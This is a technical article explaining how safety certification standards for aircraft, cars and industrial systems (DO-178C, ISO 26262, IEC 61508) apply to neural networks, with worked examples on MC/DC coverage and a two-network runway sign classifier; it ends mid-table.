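# Neural networks and the certification standards for safety-critical software

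## What the three standards ask of software, and what a neural network is

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces, apply a car's brakes or shut down a chemical reactor. Its makers usually have to show that they followed a recognised safety standard. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft, ISO 26262 the electronics of road vehicles, and IEC 61508 industrial control equipment. The committees that wrote these standards assumed that people would write programs line by line from a list of requirements. A neural network gets its behaviour from examples instead, and much of the evidence the standards require is hard or impossible to produce for it.

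The certification gap is the difference between the evidence a safety standard requires and the evidence engineers can produce for a neural network. Engineers disagree about how to handle it. Some believe no tool will ever close it. Others think the current standards already allow a neural network in less critical roles. Some want regulators to write new objectives, and others would have ordinary software monitor the network, so that safety depends on that software instead.

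### Certification and integrity levels

Certification assures the public that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes it as the scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about a system to support claims about its safety. Some evidence concerns the product (test results, proofs) and some concerns how people built it (reviews, coding rules). When a committee writes a standard, it works out the argument and decides which evidence to require, so the manufacturer only has to supply that evidence. Rushby considers it a weakness that the committees generally did not write down their reasoning, because an engineer who wants to replace an old kind of evidence with a new one has to guess what the old one was for.

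Authorities approve aircraft software only as part of the aircraft, engine or propeller they certify, according to Van Eikema Hommes's *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (2016). DO-178C is not law. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. Regulation is looser for cars. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, is voluntary, and American manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet the separate federal safety rules. IEC 61508 is also the parent of standards for railways, medical devices, nuclear plants and the process industries, according to *IEC/EN 61508, EN 50716, IEC/EN 60601, IEC/EN 61513, IEC/EN 61511, and DO-178*, an overview by the test-tool vendor Verifysoft.

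Each standard sets its requirements for a piece of software by integrity level, the degree of rigour needed given how bad a failure would be.

| Standard | Field | Levels, from least to most strict | What fixes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software in civil aircraft | DAL E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure to which the software could lead, from no safety effect (E) to catastrophe (A) |
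| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | ASIL A, B, C, D, with "QM" (ordinary quality management) beneath them | Severity of the harm, exposure to the situation, and people's ability to control it |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | Tolerable probability of a dangerous failure |

The letters run in opposite directions: level A is the strictest in an aircraft and the most lenient in a car.

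In aviation, the levels are based on target failure rates. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent safe flight and landing, should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each of those hundred conditions must be rarer than one in 10⁹ hours for none to occur in the life of the fleet. The next two less severe categories have limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour.

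The software standard, however, contains no failure rates for software. It treats software as correct or incorrect with respect to its requirements, and requires more evidence of correctness when a failure would be more serious. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, had 28 objectives for level D, 57 for level C, 65 for level B and 66 for level A. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since nobody has shown why a longer list of correctness checks should yield a particular failure rate. He tentatively suggests that each further check raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs.

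Car makers determine their level differently. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a car leaving a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control engaged. The forward radar may lose the vehicle ahead, and the car may run into it. Severity gets the highest score, S3. Exposure gets only E2 because drivers are seldom in this situation, and controllability gets C0 or C1 because the driver can supposedly just brake. The three scores combine to QM, which takes a potentially fatal hazard out of the safety process, at least for this scenario. The final rating comes from the worst scenario. Van Eikema Hommes could not see what evidence supported the controllability score.

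### One requirement, from hazard to test

The standards all assume a chain of documents that leads from a real-world hazard to a line of code and a test. Rushby's example is a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. The designers add a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires, and then they have to consider what that system could do wrong. For example, it could fail to respond to a fire or discharge when there is none.

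Suppose the system engineers decide that the extinguisher should fire only when the crew has armed it and a sensor reports a fire. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement: when the system is armed, command a discharge if either the smoke sensor or the heat sensor reports fire. A low-level requirement adds the signal names, the thresholds and how often the program must check them. A programmer then writes:

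```
if (armed and (smoke or heat))
    discharge = true
```

To test the requirement, a tester arms the system on a test rig, feeds in a smoke signal and checks that the discharge command appears. The expected result has to come from the requirement, because a result recorded from running the code would match even if the code were wrong.

Traceability is the written record of these links. An assessor can start from the cargo fire and find the lines of code that deal with it, or start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) write in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that DO-178C requires this two-way link between requirements at every level, source code and test data, whatever development style a company prefers.

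ISO 26262 arranges the same chain as a V. Engineers work down the left arm from safety requirements through the architecture to single units of code, then up the right arm, testing each stage against its counterpart. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that a safety goal inherits the integrity level (ASIL) of the hazard it addresses, as does every requirement derived from that goal. The process assumes a complete specification of the component to check each refinement against.

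Airliners have a very good safety record, and when Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error. There had been lesser incidents, and he attributed essentially all of the software failures to faulty requirements and none to programming mistakes. So the lower part of the chain, from requirement to code to test, seems to work, and the failures seem to start when people decide what the software should do.

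### Why testers measure the structure of the code

DO-178C has two checks on the completeness of testing. Requirements coverage establishes that every requirement has tests, and structural coverage measures how much of the program's structure those tests exercise.

The second check exists because a program can contain code that no requirement mentions. Suppose the programmer of the fire system also added a branch that blocks the discharge while a maintenance flag is set. Every requirement has a test, and every test passes because the testers didn't know about the flag and never set it. A coverage tool will report that the tests never executed that branch. Either a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) likewise attributes a shortfall in coverage to missing requirements or unspecified behaviour.

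Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to DO-178B, that any test added to run a neglected branch must come from a requirement. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the code leaves out, and the people who write them tend to accept whatever the code does as correct. On this account, coverage measures the tests, and Hayhurst and colleagues dislike the common phrase "MC/DC testing" because it blurs that point.

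DO-178C uses three measures of test coverage. Level C software needs statement coverage, which means that every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision comes out both true and false. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, and the conditions that make it up are single true-or-false items, such as "smoke". Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. MC/DC was the only objective that DO-178B applied to level A but not level B. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) confirms that DO-178C keeps MC/DC at level A and decision coverage at level B, both "with independence", which means that someone outside the development team must do the verification.

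The fire system's decision has the form "A and (B or C)", with A for armed, B for smoke and C for heat. One test, with A and B true and C false (TTF for short), runs every statement and so achieves statement coverage. Adding FTF makes the decision false as well, which achieves decision coverage. But these two tests would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the sensors and written just "A". The tester needs two more tests for MC/DC, TFF and TFT.

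| A, B, C | A and (B or C) | Use in MC/DC |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | true | not needed |
| TTF | true | with FTF isolates A; with TFF isolates B |
| TFT | true | with TFF isolates C |
| TFF | false | with TTF isolates B; with TFT isolates C |
| FTT | false | not needed |
| FTF | false | with TTF isolates A |
| FFT | false | not needed |
| FFF | false | not needed |

Only A changes between TTF and FTF, and the outcome changes with it. The same is true of B between TTF and TFF, and of C between TFF and TFT. Four tests are therefore enough, whereas the full truth table needs eight. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under this strict form of MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination.

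MC/DC saves few tests when a decision has only three conditions, but some decisions have many more. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from level A software in five airborne units. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Exhaustively testing a decision with 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

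Using so few tests can leave errors undetected. If the programmer had written "exclusive or" in place of "or", all four tests would still pass, because none of them sets both sensors to true. In a fire with both smoke and heat, the extinguisher would stay off. MC/DC also does little to check arithmetic. It treats "altitude greater than 2,500" as one condition, and tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy it, although they would still pass if the threshold were wrong by thousands of feet. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, but as good requirements-based testing, which MC/DC does not enforce.

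B can affect the outcome only when A is true and C is false, so TTF and TFF are the only pair that isolates it. If the equipment cannot produce one of those inputs, B stays uncovered. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025) shows the same problem in a minimal set of six tests for a five-condition decision, and proposes software that searches for another minimal set. If the programmer writes the fire system's logic in the equivalent form "(A and B) or (A and C)", the strict rule cannot be met, because DO-178 counts the two As as separate conditions and neither can change without the other. A looser variant, masking MC/DC, allows other conditions to change as long as they cannot influence the result. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how GCC, a widely used free compiler, has measured this variant automatically since its 2024 release.

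The other two standards, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, rate the same measures "recommended" or "highly recommended". The ISO 26262 entries are based on *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) and, for MC/DC, a page by the software company Qt. The IEC 61508 entries are based on a summary by the test-tool vendor Parasoft.

| Measure | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Required at levels C, B and A | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and D | Recommended at SIL 1, highly recommended at SIL 2 to 4 |
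| Decision or branch coverage | Required at levels B and A | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B to D | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| MC/DC | Required at level A | Highly recommended at ASIL D | Recommended at SIL 1 to 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |

ISO 26262 appears to relax statement coverage as the danger rises. It does so because the stronger measures take over at the upper levels.

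Rushby finds three purposes in the MC/DC objective. It makes testing thorough, forces people to write requirements detailed enough that tests based on them reach every branch of the code, and exposes unreachable code. A new coverage measure for neural networks might serve only the first purpose without anyone noticing the loss of the other two.

### Partitioning, static analysis and hazard analysis

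Partitioning keeps software parts separate in memory, time and communication so that one cannot disturb another. Older aircraft had much of this separation already, because the autopilot and the flight management system each had their own computers. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared machines, so the operating system and the network have to keep a fault in one function from spreading to the rest, even when the hardware develops faults. ISO 26262 calls this goal "freedom from interference", meaning that no failure spreads from one element to another and breaks a safety requirement.

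Static analysis establishes facts about a program without running it. A tool reads the code and looks for problems such as a possible division by zero or a breach of MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts the use of riskier features of the C language. These tools also work on the code around neural networks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that a commercial analyser found possible divisions by zero in the training code of YOLO, an image-recognition network.

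Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. It comes first, and all later work depends on it, because a hazard that nobody lists gets no requirement and no test. ISO 26262 limits this analysis to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Van Eikema Hommes points out that this can leave out accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly.

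### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of small identical steps, which engineers call neurons. A neuron takes some numbers as input, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds the products together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple neuron function:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f* is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the neuron returns 0. For the inputs 2 and 0.2, the sum is 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4, and it returns 1.4.

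A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that detects fire in camera images, the first layer would receive the brightness of the pixels, and the last might produce a single number that represents the likelihood of a fire.

The weights come from training rather than being chosen by hand. A program shows the network many examples with known answers, measures how far off its outputs are, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The final weights depend on the details of this process as well as on the examples. Salay and colleagues note that training twice on the same examples can produce quite different weights, even when the two networks behave alike. After training, engineers can fix the weights permanently, producing a frozen network that performs the same calculation every time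 it runs. Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to frozen networks because a network that keeps learning in flight adds further difficulty.

The program that runs a simple frozen network of this kind is short:

```
for each layer L
    for each neuron i in L
        sum = bias[L][i]
        for each input j
            sum = sum + weight[L][i][j] * input[j]
        output[i] = max(0, sum)
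    input = output
```

The code that runs a neural network consists of three loops, some arithmetic and one comparison. If a thousand inputs feed three layers of a thousand neurons each, the table of weights and biases holds 3,003,000 numbers. A network ten times larger would need a larger table but could run on the same few lines of code.

This code is unusually easy to handle as conventional software. A low-level requirement can describe the weighted sum exactly, and each line traces to it. The comparison inside the ReLU is a single condition, with no ands or ors. Tests can also cover the code quickly. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. But the network's learned function is in the table of numbers. Someone could replace the fire detector's table with one for recognising runway signs and, if the layout of layers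 were the same, the code would not change.

The difference is clearest in traceability. An assessor can still trace the cargo fire to a requirement that the network recognise fire in an image. In the old system, the next step was a line that named smoke and heat. For the network, the next step is a set of example images, which serves as the detailed specification and is necessarily incomplete, as Salay and colleagues observe. The step after that is a table of weights, in which the 83rd weight of the 417th neuron in the second layer might be −0.0312. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to say which part of the network's task such a number performs.

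## The view that no tool can close the gap

The most pessimistic view of the certification gap is that better tools will never close it. A tool checks a program against something, and for a neural network that something is often missing. The argument has four premises:

1. The standards accept software on evidence that each piece of it meets a written requirement, and that the requirement leads back to a hazard.
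2. A trained network has no written requirements for its parts, because nobody decided what any single weight should do.
3. Engineers often choose a network because nobody can write down the requirement for the whole task either. The usual example is "recognise a pedestrian".
4. A tool compares a thing with a criterion. It cannot supply a criterion that nobody has written.

If all four are true, better tools will give engineers more measurements of a network without ever showing that it conforms to its requirements.

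Few people dispute what the standards assume. IEC 61508 requires developers to specify the software's safety functions, according to the IEC's summary of the software part (IEC, 2010). ISO 26262 likewise assumes a complete specification.

Aviation engineers have described how machine learning breaks the link between requirements and code. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), reviewed whether current aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. The committee summarised the problem in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and they can trace its source code to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine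 develops the low-level design, which people can neither understand directly nor trace directly to a function.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how engineers usually give each risk in ordinary software its own countermeasure and test each one separately. With a neural network, the countermeasure may be a batch of extra training images, such as pictures taken at night. The engineers cannot be certain what effect those images had, and the retrained network may do worse on a different risk that an earlier batch had addressed.

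The pedestrian example comes from research on driver assistance that Salay and colleagues discuss. People seem to grasp everyday categories partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. TR 5469 raises the same difficulty with a person in a wheelchair, but also gives a counterexample. Existing standards for industrial safety sensors define person detection in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a set tolerance. Engineers can trace that requirement whatever technology they use. So the third premise is true of some tasks and false of others, depending on whether a measurable substitute for "person" is good enough.

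The difficulty also comes more from the task than from the network. If nobody can specify exactly what counts as a pedestrian, a hand-written pedestrian detector would have no complete specification either.

The maintenance flag in the cargo-fire program shows why a tool needs a criterion. After the coverage tool found the untested branch, people could use the requirements to decide what to do about it. A similar tool might report that the 417th neuron of a fire-detecting network returned zero in every test. There may be too few tests, or the neuron may be useless, but no requirement mentions that neuron, so the engineers have no criterion for deciding which.

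### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says a neural network cannot be certified may mean that no specification exists, that checking the network takes too much computation, or that its rare failures would take too long to observe. Different evidence would refute each of these claims.

The argument above depends on the claim about specification. That claim could be refuted by writing a specification of a perception task that assessors accept as complete, or by extracting from the trained network a description of its behaviour that people can understand and check. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 allows for the second approach in theory, since people could treat the network like other software if they could explain its behaviour completely, but describes it as generally the harder route. Salay and colleagues add that any internal structure emerges from training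 and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on slightly different examples, so a description of one version might be useless for the next.

Salay and colleagues come close to this view, since they think some perception tasks may be impossible to specify even in principle. Two discussion groups at a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, were more guarded. Both described a serious gap, but neither called it permanent. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, describes both discussions. The first group argued that testing works for ordinary systems because hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones, which gives engineers a validated theory of what to control and which faults to look for. Engineers "as yet lack a theory" of this kind for learned models. The group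 would limit networks to functions whose failure people can accept, and use those to gain experience. The second group described a gap between what an engineer means by the task and the features the network uses, and thought that for many complex systems only repeated rounds of validation and revised requirements might close it.

The claim about computation had more support at Dagstuhl. Troubitsyna and colleagues report general agreement that formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, although participants had already verified decision-making and path-planning components. Proving a safety-relevant property of a network as large as those in real products, within a realistic project budget, would refute this claim. Better algorithms might make such a proof possible, but they would not supply the missing specification. A prover needs a property to prove, and the requirement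 is written in terms of pedestrians, while the network receives pixels.

The claim about rare failures rests on arithmetic. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to complete the 10⁹ hours in which aviation tolerates roughly one catastrophic failure. A sound way to infer such a low rate from a much shorter period of operation would refute the claim, and a regulator could make it irrelevant by accepting a higher rate. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. Showing such a low rate is just as hard for conventional software, but DO-178C avoids the problem by requiring evidence of correctness instead of a failure rate. The problem matters more for a network only because much of that evidence is missing.

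### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues tried to measure the gap for cars. The software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 contains 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside individual units and would program the architecture conventionally. They sorted the 34 techniques by whether each works for a learned component without changes to the technique, works after adaptation, or does not apply.

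Many techniques need no change, mostly because they treat the component as a black box. A tester can try boundary values on a network as easily as on a program. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, also works because they can break connections or change weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, needs adaptation because nobody can understand a network by reading its weights. About 40 per cent of the techniques do not apply. One, for example, forbids using the same variable name for more than one thing, and a learned function has no variable names.

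That figure is a weaker measure of danger than it might seem. The rule on names exists to help people read code and notice mistakes, and its irrelevance to a network doesn't make the network more hazardous. The three-loop program that runs the network has variables and can easily follow the rule. Salay and colleagues point out that the list favours languages such as C and Java, and makes it hard to accept well-established alternatives that have nothing to do with AI. A more worrying result is that most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels.

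They also looked for new kinds of failure and found none. A bad training set is a new kind of fault, but it still causes a wrong output for some input, which existing failure analysis covers.

They propose changing the standard. It could state the purpose of each technique, so that a call for "accepted clarity increasing" methods would replace the rule on variable names. Where a task cannot be fully specified, they would accept a partial specification. For example, engineers can filter out false detections by specifying that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall. They would discourage networks that go straight from raw sensor data to steering commands, because these have no separate components to assess. They also doubt that better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough at high integrity levels, and would require back-up measures such as a second recogniser trained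 on different data.

The certification gap is the difference between the evidence a standard requires and the evidence engineers can produce. The argument from missing specifications shows at most that tools cannot enable engineers to produce all the required evidence. A defender of the pessimistic view can rightly reply that relaxing a requirement is not the same as meeting it, but the argument leaves open whether a committee could safely require different evidence. The aviation committee seems to think it could at lower levels. After the *Statement of Concerns*, it began writing a new standard, and the August 2025 draft excluded anything above level C. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) also starts from the failure of conventional standards to address machine learning and then proposes guidance.

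### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 is unusual among the three standards in mentioning AI by name. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, reports that the 2010 edition lists AI as "not recommended" at every level above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The post applies this to AI in general, but the entry is a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques, so it covers only AI that corrects faults in a system. The 2010 edition has no comparable recommendation for a network that performs the safety function itself.

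TR 5469 notes that the row is under review. It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I using existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which are available. For class III, no adequate methods are known. Class III is therefore the closest match in the standards to the pessimistic view, but it describes what was known in 2024 and does not predict whether such methods will be found. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition puts the code libraries beneath a network in class I and says the learned model is more likely to be in class II or III.

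The worked example in TR 5469 is a neural network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. TR 5469 places it in class II, partly because engineers can specify the data even if they can't specify a pedestrian. Under one sample rule, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third person marks a random tenth of the images. A sceptic would say that such rules control how people prepare the examples but not what the network learns from them. TR 5469 itself states that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Placing the network in class II means judging that the extra methods are good enough, which the sceptic disputes.

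The third edition of IEC 61508 will build on these classes. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software with additional requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The new software part reached its final-text stage in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The rail sector is more cautious. A draft amendment to the European rail software standard, *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge machine learning's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

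### The objection from alternative methods

Developers can still use a technique that IEC 61508-3 marks "not recommended". Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, explains that the technique tables in the standard's Annexes A and B are recommendations, not checklists. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, should record their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, accepts alternative techniques that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate. Aviation also leaves room for alternatives, because the FAA recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance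 but not necessarily the only one.

A manufacturer does not have to assess a neural network with methods meant for C programs. It can propose other evidence and defend it. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) consider IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" for this purpose and suggest a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. A safety case can cover matters that no standard mentions.

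Those who hold this view reply that the standard lets developers choose their methods but still expects those methods to serve a requirement. The 61508 Association guide calls for validation cases for every software safety requirement at every integrity level. A substitute technique also has to serve every purpose of the one it replaces. On Rushby's account, for example, a substitute for MC/DC would have to make people write detailed requirements as well as make tests thorough. A safety case has the same problem, and Myklebust and colleagues list acceptance criteria among the new and challenging topics for AI.

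*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no single method that was sufficient at all levels of criticality. According to the review, formal verification, runtime monitoring (checking a network's outputs while it is in use) and restrictions on system design each meet only some certification objectives. A combination of methods might still be sufficient.

The reply is also weaker at some integrity levels than at others. The 61508 Association guide reproduces an informal scale of rigour from IEC 61508-3. The lowest grade, which includes field trials and closed-box testing based on judgement, needs few or no objective acceptance criteria. The middle grade needs objective criteria, such as a coverage measure, and the highest needs systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. SIL 1 and 2 require only the lowest grade, SIL 3 requires the middle grade where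 it is available, and SIL 4 requires the highest available. A network whose behaviour nobody can fully specify therefore has its best chance of meeting the standard at SIL 1 and 2.

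## The view that existing standards can already take a frozen network at lower criticality

Many of DO-178C's requirements do not suit a neural network, but the least critical aircraft software does not have to meet most of them. Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center went through the standard one objective at a time. They concluded that a network can meet every objective that applies at level D, the lowest level that has any.

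This argument applies only to frozen networks. A frozen network is deterministic, which makes tests repeatable but doesn't make the output right. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a frozen network that gets an image wrong will get it wrong every time.

### Where the network goes in the chain of documents

DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements, source code and structural coverage apply only at level C and above. A level D developer has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but has much freedom in how to get from those requirements to the program.

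Dmitriev and colleagues put the network in those steps. They borrow the idea from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers first build a mathematical model of the software and then produce the code from it. Such a model can serve as the low-level requirements. A trained network is also a mathematical model from which a programmer can write code, so in their scheme the system engineers train the network and give it to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a function, but level D does not require this.

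The scheme depends on how the developer classifies the weights. DO-178C has another category that seems to fit them, the parameter data item, which is a file, such as a configuration table, that changes what the software does without changing the executable code. Even at level D, the developer has to show that such a file is correct and complete, which means verifying all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network and therefore do not use the category. An assessor could object that the definition fits a table of weights fairly well, since a new table can make the same code recognise something else. The developer could avoid the definition by compiling the weights into the executable code, but this would not make the network easier to verify.

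### The runway sign classifier at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a hypothetical runway sign classifier to try out the scheme. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead during taxiing, and a network finds the airport signs. The level depends on how the aircraft uses the result.

| Variant | Use | Level |
|---|---|---|
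| RSC-FB ("flight bag") | Reads signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them | D |
| RSC-SM ("safety monitor") | Warns the crew of signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if they do not react; the pilot can override it | C |
| RSC-AU ("autonomy") | Helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A, depending on the aircraft category |

Airport signs are a convenient choice because an FAA circular specifies their appearance, including a red background for mandatory instructions and a yellow one for information. Engineers can therefore specify a sign far more fully than they can a pedestrian. The classifier must recognise signs less than 75 metres away with at least 95 per cent precision, in normal light and clear visibility. The team chose these system-level numbers arbitrarily. For the network, they restated the distance as a sign height of 10 to 30 pixels in a 128-by-128-pixel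 image.

The network is YOLOv2, a common object detector. It draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as mandatory or information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words. The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated about 1,000 in the flight simulator FlightGear, at four airports and in varied weather and light, and kept 500 of them. They used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. They also marked the signs by hand in about 50 frames from YouTube videos of aircraft taxiing.

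In the group's first analysis, the high-level requirements were written sentences. For the classifier, the group added the training images to the requirements. A badly placed box around a sign in a training image therefore counts as an error in a requirement, and reviewers have to check the images for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written requirements.

The table shows 11 of level D's development and verification objectives. The group leaves out the objective for parameter data items, because it does not use them, and one for partitioning, because partitioning separates software of different levels and the group considers only level D. Level D's remaining objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, which differ little between a network and other software. A "derived" requirement in the table is one that does not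 come from a requirement higher up.

| Level D objective | How the group handles it |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Written requirements plus the training images |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment | Every requirement counts as derived, since no aircraft project stands above this one; no formal safety assessment |
| Develop the software architecture | The network is a single component with nothing to divide |
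| Produce the executable code and load it on the target computer | Ordinary methods would do; not carried out |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | The same text serves as both; peers reviewed the images |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Peer review of text and images |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | The same text serves as both; peers reviewed the links from images to text |
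| Code complies with high-level requirements | Tests on normal images, on a PC |
| Code is robust | Tests on abnormal images, on a PC |
| Code is compatible with the target computer | Ordinary methods would do; not carried out |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Peers confirmed that each requirement had tests |

Two of these objectives hold almost by definition for the written text, because a document is always consistent with itself, and DO-331 allows this. The network could still fail the tests. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. The abnormal images showed signs in poor light or fog, or objects with writing that were not signs. In bad visibility, the network could pass by finding the sign or by reporting nothing.

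At first the network did worse on the test images than it had in validation. The team usually traced this to too few training images of some condition or to imprecise boxes in the simulator data. After they corrected the data and retrained the network, its average precision on the synthetic and real test images together rose above 99 per cent. This supports treating data as requirements, and it fits Rushby's observation that failures of aircraft software come from faulty requirements.

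The score is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The team studied failures on the test images before retraining, so those images influenced the final network. The 50 real frames are also too few to establish 95 per cent precision. Even if the frames were independent and the network got them all right, its true error rate could be nearly 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method, and say full-scale testing on real images would be expensive.

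### Two networks at level C

The safety monitor variant has to meet further objectives, several of which concern the weights. The low-level requirements have to trace to the high-level ones, and tests have to cover both the low-level requirements and every statement of the code. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed making up for the missing evidence with redundancy, an established aviation technique. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built the system a year later in *Runway Sign Classifier*.

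The system runs two different networks on the same view, and a small program compares their answers. A wrong answer from a single network could trigger a false warning or needless braking, but with two networks it gets through only if both make matching errors at the same moment. The group therefore assigns each network level D, where the objectives the networks cannot meet do not apply, and keeps the system as a whole at level C.

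The networks have to differ for this to work. The first is the YOLOv2 network from the level D version, which has a 19-layer core and finds and classifies signs in a single stage. The second is Faster R-CNN, which has a 50-layer core and proposes regions that might contain a sign, then classifies them. A different person built the second network, in Python instead of MATLAB, and trained it on images from another flight simulator, X-Plane. The requirements also call for different hardware for each network and separate people to verify them.

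The comparator first checks that both networks report the same class of sign. It then measures how well their boxes agree:

overlap = area the two boxes share ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. If the score is below 0.32, the comparator marks the output as invalid; otherwise it passes on the first network's answer. Suppose both networks draw a box 40 pixels wide and 15 high around a sign, but one box sits 20 pixels, half the sign's width, to the right of the other. The boxes share 300 square pixels and together cover 900, so they score 0.33 and count as agreeing. One more pixel of displacement lowers the score to 0.31, and the comparator marks the output as invalid.

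The group measured the overlap on the FlightGear test images, where it averaged 0.66, and chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. This method measures how often the comparator will interrupt the system, but not how many wrong answers it will let through. The comparator can also block a correct answer. If one network sees a "do not enter" sign and the other misses it, the crew gets no warning. Two networks that each missed one sign in ten, independently, would together fail to confirm 19 in 100.

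The group then went through 23 objectives from DO-178C and DO-331 that apply at level C but not at level D, leaving out those for source code.

| Treatment | Objectives |
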